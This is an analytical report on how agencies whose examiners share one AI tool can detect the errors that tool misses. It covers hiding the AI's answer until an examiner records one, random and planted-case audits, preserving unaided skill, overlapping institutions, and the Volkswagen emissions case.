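The *hybrid confirmation tree* is a procedure that hides the AI's answer from everyone who judges the case. A person and an AI decide separately, and the decision stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They simulated the procedure by taking decisions that people had made without AI and working out the result for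 every possible pair of people.

The hybrid procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so cases took about 1.2 to 1.5 human decisions on average instead of one.

The gain came from cases the AI got right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the hybrid procedure did about 12 points worse than advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

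That last result matters more than the overall gain to an agency worried about a blind class, because the tool is never right in that class. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the benefits outweighed the losses. At the same rates, the two procedures would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time.

The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they can't have copied its mistakes. But they looked at the same photograph or video, and whatever misled the AI often misled them too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and interpret it similarly. In the paper's mathematical model, the procedure could outperform both the AI alone and a majority of three people only if human and AI decisions were not too closely correlated.

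The comparison probably also makes advice look safer than it would be in an inspectorate. In six of the ten datasets, people had judged the same case before they saw the AI's answer. Judging first may have helped them resist wrong advice, although the researchers did not test this. An examiner who opens a file already marked "safe" by the tool has not had the chance to judge the case first.

An agency could easily copy this feature by hiding the tool's finding until the examiner has recorded one. If examiners can then revise their finding, the agency should keep both versions so that it can measure how often they switch to the tool's answer and whether switching improves the finding. The main drawback is the time it takes, since every examiner has to read the file first. Examiners may also ignore much of the tool's correct advice, as the people in these datasets did.

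### Counting votes or following up every flag

Another weakness of the hybrid procedure is that two votes out of three decide the case, so the tool and a colleague can outvote a person who spots a violation. The table below compares this rule with other arrangements in the two-reader example. In the last column, unaided people catch 47% of blind-class violations instead of 80%. The 47% figure is the rate at which tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers in other tasks, and it serves only as an illustration.

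| Who reads each file | Human readings a year | Escaped violations, out of 500 | If the blind class is also hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers without the tool | 20,000 | 20 | 32 |
| Two readers who both see the tool | 20,000 | 42 | 46 |
| One reader who sees the tool and one who does not | 20,000 | 11 | 27 |
| The tool and one unaided reader, with a second to break ties | about 10,100 | 36 | 57 |
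| The tool and one unaided reader, following up every flag | 10,000 | 10 | 27 |
| The tool and two unaided readers, following up every flag | 20,000 | 2 | 14 |

If the blind class is hard for people too, breaking ties by majority lets through more violations than any other arrangement, including having both readers defer to the tool. If the agency instead follows up every flag, the tool and one unaided reader miss fewer violations than two unaided readers, with half the human reading. But the agency must then check more false alarms, which the table leaves out, and whoever checks the flags might dismiss some correct ones.

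A study of eye screening shows the same weakness in a majority rule. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye that three retina specialists had each labelled without AI. They combined these labels with an AI's answers to simulate a process in which the AI and one specialist read each photograph first and another specialist settled any disagreement. For macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, this corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms, depending on which specialists took part, but only 3% to 30% of the cases the AI missed. For diabetic eye disease, it corrected about half of the missed cases.

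Baek and colleagues note that arbitration can correct an AI's error only when the human readers do not share it. The specialists disagreed most about macular degeneration. One diagnosed it in 7.8% of the photographs and another in 17.4%. The final figure was 14.2%, with a senior ophthalmologist deciding the cases on which the three could not agree. Even so, two of the three combinations of AI and specialists found more of the disease than the specialists did by themselves, because this AI missed few cases. The procedure also nearly halved the number of human readings. Two members of the team work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

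*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated replacing the second human reader with an AI in 275,900 breast screening examinations. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the human workload still fell by 30% to 45%. At the British sites, the share of cancers found fell from 86.1% to 83.9%. The simulation gave the AI little opportunity to raise that share, because when the AI flagged a case that both original readers had cleared, the researchers kept the readers' decision. Any cancer that only the AI had spotted therefore still counted as missed. An agency that followed up every flag would have looked at those cases again.

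### Random audits of cleared files

Hiding the tool from readers does nothing for files that the agency has already closed. Its quality unit can reopen some of those at random and give them to auditors who have not seen the tool's output. The number of files they need to read is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − pd),

where *c* is the chance the agency wants of finding at least one escaped violation, *p* is the share of files that contain one, and *d* is the chance that an auditor catches it.

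In the two-reader example, about 42 of the 10,000 files contain an escaped violation from the blind class, and an unaided auditor catches 80% of these. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors have to read about 880 files drawn from the whole year's work. Drawing only from cleared files reduces this to about 840. Auditors who use the tool catch only 8% of such violations, so they would need about 8,800 files, which is most of the year's work. (The formula slightly overstates a number this large, because it allows for drawing the same file twice.)

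*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a much easier case, in which organisations check whether their staff understand research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the staff's contributions would fail such a check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. An inspectorate needs far more audits because violations that escape its examiners are rare.

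The 880 audits would add about 4% to the agency's 20,000 readings a year and find about three escaped violations on average. A manager could mistake three violations for ordinary slips, so auditors should record what kind of file each one came from and search for more like it. They would need to read about 1,860 files for a 95% chance of finding at least three.

Audits of this size are better at revealing a problem than at measuring it. If 880 audits found three violations, the agency's best estimate would be that 43 had escaped, but any number from about 9 to 125 would be reasonably consistent with the result. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result about *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the check's margin of error must shrink in proportion to the model's error rate, halving the error rate means the check takes at least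 about four times as much work. It also proves that no method can guarantee an accurate measure of calibration without using some of the correct answers, even if another language model acts as a judge.

Long AI summaries create the same difficulty within a single file. If a summary makes 50 claims and one is false, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If the summary makes 200 claims, the chance falls to 5%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends checking more claims in longer summaries or limiting their length. Its experiments used sets of claims with known answers and auditors who never made mistakes, so real audits would probably find fewer false claims.

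An agency could save work by auditing the files on which the tool is least confident. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to do this while controlling the share of errors that go unaudited. But confidence scores save work only if they tend to be lower when the tool is wrong. A tool that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius may give undercooked batches confidence scores as high as the rest. The agency should therefore audit at least some files chosen at random, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends.

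### Why existing records cannot replace an audit

Some questions cannot be answered from the records an agency already has, however many there are, so analysing those records may not spare a manager the cost of 880 audits. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove this limit in *Multi-Agent Screening* for AI agents that screen a collection of items and pass some to a human expert, who judges only those.

Their first theorem assumes that all the agents rely on the same internal description of each item, and that this description leaves out something that matters. Because the agents' answers depend only on the description, they would follow the same pattern whether or not it matched the truth. No analysis of the answers can then distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, and adding agents does not help.

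The expert's decisions add some information, as Chang and Zhang show with an imaginary conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of those, so the organisers know that 60% of the nominations were good. But nobody has read the other 800 papers, and any number of them might be acceptable. The AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers.

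Knowing which AI reviewers nominated each paper narrows the range of how many acceptable papers they could have missed. Of the 120 accepted papers, each of the three reviewers alone nominated 30, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers the third reviewer missed, the first found 30 that the second missed, the second found 30 that the first missed, and both found 6. If the second was at least as likely to find the papers in this group that the first found as those the first missed, then all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Together they therefore found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or about 44%.

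This is the method ecologists use to count fish, with the result treated as a minimum. When reviewers defer to the same tool, that minimum can be correct but almost useless, as in the two-reader example, where it is less than one violation.

Chang and Zhang then suppose that the conference can obtain 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the first three would add at most 30 acceptable papers. If the experts instead read 192 of the 800 rejected papers, chosen at random, the organisers could estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the minimum of 150 missed papers is right, the experts would also find at least 36 of them on average. The audit would be the same size however many AI reviewers there were. But the experts' judgement is the standard in this calculation, so such an audit would not help an agency whose auditors make the same mistakes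 as the tool.

### Ordinary searches alongside AI flags

People can also search for the kinds of error that a tool can't detect. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the cost of the benefits. States can lower their rates by having experienced staff recheck cases before paying benefits, but they don't have enough staff to recheck every case.

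In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways for staff to use their review time. With risk scores, staff search the cases most likely to contain an error, taking ten minutes for each part of a case. With AI flags, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, which take staff five minutes each to check. In the combined approach, staff check all the flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The data on errors did not depend on the tool, because they came from random samples of cases in which state auditors had re-interviewed recipients and gathered new information.

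Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags fell short because the simulated tool could find only errors that left a trace in the file. If an applicant never mentioned a job, no document would contradict the application. In Massachusetts, the tool had found all the errors it could while the state was still above 6%, and ordinary searches brought the rate down.

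Under the combined approach, once a case had a flag, staff checked the flag and did not search the rest of the case. They might correct a mistyped rent figure without looking for undisclosed income. When Chohlas-Wood let staff search the unflagged parts of flagged cases too, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, although usually at a higher cost. An inspectorate that stops searching a case once it has checked the flag could miss other problems in the same way.

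The results depend heavily on assumptions, since Chohlas-Wood did not test a real AI tool. The simulated tool caught 80% of the errors that left a trace, each independently of the others, but a tool that cannot detect a certain type of error might miss it in thousands of cases. The simulation also gave ordinary searches the same 50% chance of finding undisclosed income as of finding a typing mistake, which seems generous for a ten-minute check. The results show what a combined approach could achieve, but they are not evidence that it would work this well.

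### Planting cases with known answers

Random audits require hundreds of files because violations are rare. An agency can avoid this by creating test files that contain violations and mixing them into the ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this in 2015, and *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory extended the programme to six sections, including drugs and fingerprints.

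In the firearms section, examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. To make a test case, quality staff fire guns that the police plan to destroy or that belong to the laboratory or its employees. They mark the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light and package them as the police would. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 such cases up to June 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive.

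Examiners gave inconclusive answers in 74% of comparisons of items from different guns, but in only 31% of comparisons of items from the same gun. The laboratory does not count an inconclusive answer as an error, and it had made many of the cases difficult on purpose. But ordinary casework could not have revealed this pattern, because nobody knows for certain which gun fired a bullet in a real case. An agency that shares an AI tool needs to find patterns like this.

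Planted cases reveal only the faults that their designers thought to test for. The Houston laboratory's reference collection lacks some of the guns that turn up in real cases. Likewise, an agency that planted undercooked batches only in Celsius logs would not learn from them that its tool misread Fahrenheit.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its undercover testers carry guns and imitation bombs through checkpoints. *Covert Testing*, a web page about the tests, also describes software that adds pictures of bombs to X-ray images of real bags. The software's collection of tens of thousands of pictures grows as intelligence comes in, so it contains only threats that somebody already knows about.

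*Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that one of the TSA's two testing offices used the agency's assessment of threats to choose its tests. The other relied largely on its officials' judgement and could not ensure that its results were sound. In 2015 the TSA set up a process to fix security weaknesses that testing found. The first office submitted nine, but the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. GAO had recommended in 2016 that the TSA make airports submit complete results from the X-ray software.

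Routine equipment checks can also miss a decline in performance. TSA staff regularly calibrate their scanners, but GAO found that calibration shows only that a scanner is minimally operational. In government tests in 2015 and 2016, some explosives detectors and liquid scanners no longer met the requirements they had passed before installation. According to FedScoop, the TSA said it was "not feasible" to test with live explosives in airports. GAO later reported that the TSA had begun to require reviews of the equipment.

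An agency with a shared AI tool can also test its readers by taking a file with a violation that the tool catches, replacing the warning with an all-clear, and seeing whether the reader objects. This would measure how often readers accept a wrong all-clear, which is 90% in the two-reader example and unknown in nearly every real institution, though it would not reveal the blind class. With about 100 such files, the agency could easily distinguish an acceptance rate of 90% from one of 50%. It would have to make the false all-clears as plausible as real ones and correct the files before acting on them.

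### What unaided review costs

An unaided audit takes time but makes no finding less accurate, because it reopens a file that has already had its aided review. Managers may object that examiners do worse without the tool, and in the two-reader example each misses 20% of violations alone and 11% with help. That difference would matter if unaided reading replaced aided reading everywhere.

Replacing one of two aided readers with an unaided one can reduce the number of violations the pair misses. Suppose the agency randomly chooses 2,000 of the 10,000 files and has one of the two readers check them without the tool. The pairs would miss about two violations in those files instead of eight or nine. The unaided readers would also flag about eight violations that the tool had cleared, giving the agency a good chance of noticing the blind class. If unaided readers caught only 47% of such violations,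 the pairs would miss about five and the unaided readers would flag about five. The agency would need no extra readings, and even if each unaided reading took a third longer, total reading time would rise by only about 3%.

A more serious objection is that examiners may lose the skill to work unaided. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that has an automated checker and also pays for its staff to practise. As the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. With the least informative checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative one, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because staff have stopped practising. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods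 of the model. An agency that discovers a blind class and switches off its tool could see a similar drop.

These figures come from a simulation, and direct evidence of lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall, since the researchers did not randomly assign the use of AI.

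Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt similar rules for checking work, with a minimum of unaided practice and regular tests on cases with known answers.

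If the agency in the example has 200 examiners, the 2,000 unaided readings come to ten files per examiner each year. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to maintain their skills, so the agency would have to test the examiners and adjust the number. It would also have to check that they did the unaided readings. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often they did.

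## Separate institutions with their own evidence

An agency that has some of its readers work without the tool still decides which files they get, what counts as a violation and what happens to their findings. A separate institution can choose its own evidence, and its officials don't have to defend the agency's past decisions. But if it buys the same tool and reads the same files, it may repeat the agency's mistakes.

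### The case for duplication

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) is the best-known defence of overlapping institutions. It opens with a plane that had a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Administrative reformers wanted each task to belong to exactly one office. Landau, a political scientist, objected that such a government works only if every office is perfectly reliable.

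Part of the argument for separate institutions is arithmetic. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an illustration by Jonathan Bendor, who wrote about redundancy in government. If a car's brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000. Each new circuit costs about as much as the last but makes total failure ten times rarer.

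Landau also argued that an office with no rival has nothing to compare its results with. In an organisation with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected", according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on military purchasing. Landau wanted agencies to try competing strategies separately but at the same time, because every policy is an experiment that needs a control. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and the post argues that nobody would have known a launch could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built its own rocket.

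Both arguments depend on the second office being able to succeed where the first fails. Landau's pilot had other ways to steer, and a second rudder with the same fault would not have helped.

### Passing the unsafe and blocking the safe

The value of a second body also depends on what happens when the two disagree. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover two opposite errors NASA could make, launching an unsafe space shuttle or grounding a safe one. Checks in series, where every body must approve, make unsafe launches rarer but ground safe shuttles more often. Checks in parallel, where one approval is enough, do the reverse.

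Suppose 1,000 canneries apply for a licence, and 100 of them are unsafe. Each of two bodies wrongly approves 10% of the unsafe canneries and wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones.

| Who decides | Unsafe canneries licensed, out of 100 | Safe canneries refused, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10 | 45 |
| Both must approve, unrelated errors | 1 | about 88 |
| One approval is enough, unrelated errors | 19 | about 2 |
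| Either rule, if both make the same errors | 10 | 45 |

Requiring two approvals keeps out nine more unsafe canneries but refuses about 43 more safe ones. If the two bodies' errors are unrelated, they also give opposite rulings on about 104 canneries, about 86 of them safe. The owners of those safe canneries face delay, legal fees and contradictory instructions.

A government could respond to their complaints by giving both bodies the same tool. This would make contradictions rarer, but each body would also catch fewer of the other's mistakes. Less of this checking would be lost if only one body could issue rulings and the other had the power to investigate and publish. The owner would then have one set of instructions to follow, and disagreements between the two bodies would still become public.

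### When a second checker makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began adding guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

An extra component can disable the others. An additional engine can keep a plane in the air if the rest stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan's illustration assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also had a one in ten chance of failing, which is far too high for a real engine, a plane would crash 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. Backups can also share a weak point. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses the example of the DC-10, an airliner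 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems at once. Government departments can spread faults similarly. When HMRC added the Home Office's travel records to its Child Benefit checks, it also took on the faults in those records.

People also relax when they know someone else is checking. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards are 84% effective, five are only 56%, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong this effect was. If each new guard instead reduced every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards would be about 92% effective. Bunn added that more colleagues could make each guard more effective, because guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away. He recommended collecting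 data from mock attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to regulators. Suppose one regulator catches 80% of violations by itself. If a second joins it and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches fewer violations than the first did alone only if both relax so much that each catches less than about 55%. That would be a large drop, but examiners who defer to a shared tool can drop just as far on the kinds of violations the tool misses.

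Sagan's last concern is that people take greater risks when they trust a backup. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a critical joint of its booster rocket. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the manufacturer worried that cold weather would stop the first seal from working. Four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold disabled both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to NASA's rules on acceptable risk, under which the engineers didn't have enough data to stop the launch. HMRC took a comparable risk when it stopped families' payments and left the payroll check until afterwards.

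*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force with all these effects. The results supported two of Sagan's three concerns. Failures with a common cause made additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence in backups did not make the system backfire.

### Diesel cars on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars got past several layers of checking in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required manufacturers to test each model before sale and to test cars again once they were in use. It also tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, reports that none of this revealed a problem with the Volkswagens. The European Union relied more on government testing before sale and also missed the problem.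 These institutions were separate, but they all used standard tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

The EPA publishes the driving sequence it uses in emissions tests. In its plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admits that supervisors realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official test and turned on the full emissions controls. On the road, the software made those controls much less effective.

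In 2012 the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. They made the software check the steering wheel as well, because nobody turns it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen later added this feature to cars it had already sold and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

The researchers exposed the gap without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, knew that some European diesels polluted far more on the road than in tests. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ICCT hoped American models would do better, so that it could show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The ICCT gave Carder and Besch's centre at West Virginia University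 about $69,000 to find out.

The report by Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) describes how the team tested three diesel cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust as they drove. In the spring of 2013, they took two Volkswagens and a BMW through Californian traffic and into the hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

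Both Volkswagens passed the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit. The team had compared its portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments on one of the Volkswagens, which made it harder to blame the equipment for the high readings.

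The researchers could not order Volkswagen to explain the difference. The Californian regulator, working with the EPA, asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. Volkswagen supervisors decided to appear cooperative while concealing the software, and for over a year the company offered other explanations and proposed fixes. It admitted the truth in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. The agencies announced violations covering about 482,000 cars that month, and the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the university's researchers with raising the first questions. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

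### What was independent

The difference in method mattered most, because the software could not misidentify a drive through Los Angeles as the official test. But the road results were striking because the same cars had passed that test. A second body therefore learns most when it uses a different method to examine some of the cases the first body examined.

The researchers also measured the exhaust themselves instead of relying on the figures that manufacturers sent to the EPA.

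Neither a carmaker nor the agency that had approved the cars funded the researchers, though money from an earlier scandal had helped pay for their expertise. In 1998 the US government accused several truck-engine makers of using similar devices. As part of the settlements, six of them hired the university to propose a mobile system for measuring emissions on the road, according to a West Virginia University report.

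The ICCT had some reason to hope that the researchers would find nothing wrong, because clean cars would have helped its argument in Europe. But neither the ICCT nor the university had approved the cars, so neither would have had to admit a mistake if the researchers found a problem.

Independent evidence also has little effect unless someone can act on it. ICCT (2014) published road data on 15 diesel cars in October of that year. Nearly all the organisations that had supplied the European figures were stakeholders in the European Commission's working group on road testing, so people close to the European rules had access to road data almost a year before Volkswagen's admission. But those rules applied only to newly produced cars and did not provide for tests of cars already in use, which American regulators could require.

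### Four questions for a second body

An auditor general, a court, a newspaper or a rival regulator could check an agency whose examiners share one AI tool. The diesel case and the earlier ones suggest that knowing what the outside body shares with the agency helps to predict which errors it will miss.

| If the second body shares the agency's | It will tend to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or method | Cases on which the tool or method fails | European and American regulators that relied on standard laboratory tests |
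| Data | Anything the files leave out or get wrong | A court that reads only the agency's record |
| Staff training | Errors that the profession considers normal | State hair examiners who learned from the FBI |
| Incentive to find nothing | Errors that it would be costly to admit | Carmakers that test their own cars after sale |

A newspaper usually does well on all four questions. The reporters who uncovered the Child Benefit suspensions used the families' own accounts and stood to gain from finding a fault. But newspapers, like appeals, depend largely on people who know they have been harmed.

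An auditor can look for wrongly cleared cases without waiting for a complaint, though the National Audit Office reported on the suspensions only after the press had. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026) describes an example from New York City, which requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. The city department that enforces this rule received only two complaints in two years, and found one problem when it surveyed 32 companies. Auditors from the state comptroller's office looked at the same companies and found at least 17 problems. The auditors found more because they looked in a different way or had a stronger reason to look.

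Bank supervisors in the euro area are a harder case, because the European Central Bank's staff and their national counterparts already use some of the same AI tools. If both use a tool to read the same bank's reports, they will probably overlook the same things. They may still have different incentives, since a national supervisor might be more reluctant than the central bank to embarrass a large domestic bank. The two institutions are therefore better placed to notice each other's reluctance to act than to notice the tool's errors. They could catch more of those errors if one of them inspected some banks without first seeing the tool's output.

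American courts may also come to use AI to check agencies. The law article *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that judges often check whether an agency followed proper procedure because they cannot follow its science. AI could explain technical material to them and identify the assumptions behind a decision. The Los Angeles court that hears debt cases is preparing to use AI for other work and plans a year-long study of its assistant.

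Suppose a court used AI to review an FDA decision that staff had made with Elsa's help. The judge would have no stake in the FDA being right and would have different training from the agency's scientists. But the court could review the decision only if someone brought a case, and the judge would work mainly from a record that the agency had compiled. If Elsa had failed to retrieve an important study, that study might be missing from the record given to the court's AI. If the court also used Gemini, its AI might accept the same weak argument that Elsa had.

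### Recording who shares a model

Checking whether two bodies share a tool requires a record of the tools each one uses. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. Caputo proposes that agencies also keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in an official action, with its purpose, test results, monitoring and version history. Another rule would specify when changing a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, and so requires a formal procedure. It would have to cover changes like the FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini.

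These dossiers could show which agencies rely on the same model, but only if someone compared them. According to elmerdata, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recommended in June 2026 that agencies monitor algorithmic monoculture as a separate risk. They had studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier. No single employer could have done this study, because how widely a model is shared depends on what other employers have bought. Financial authorities have also raised concerns. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that traders who use a small number of AI models could increasingly take the same positions, and in June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements called for supervisors to get a better view of such risks.

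A list of models could mislead, however, because models from different suppliers can make almost identical mistakes, as the pair from Google and Writer did. Agencies would learn more by running their tools on a common set of cases with known answers and recording which cases each tool got wrong. Publishing those failures would also help firms that wanted to exploit them, but outsiders would find it difficult to check the results if they were kept secret.

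Another objection is that new dossiers would add to agencies' paperwork. Caputo complains that it took the EPA three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution, but answers that an agency can often reuse one evaluation of an AI system for many decisions. Courts would then practise "deference to audit", which means checking that the agency had tested its tools properly instead of deferring to its expertise. Reusing evaluations would save work, but any gap in one would affect every decision that relied on it. Judges who knew that an audit existed might also look less closely, as Sagan's guards do when they have more colleagues.

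An outside body that could test the tool itself would not have to rely on the agency's audit. The diesel study could be done for $69,000 partly because the university already had years of experience with mobile measurement and California provided a laboratory. An audit office testing an inspectorate's AI tool would need its own cases with known answers and staff who could judge them. It would have to keep paying for both, even in years when the tests found nothing wrong.
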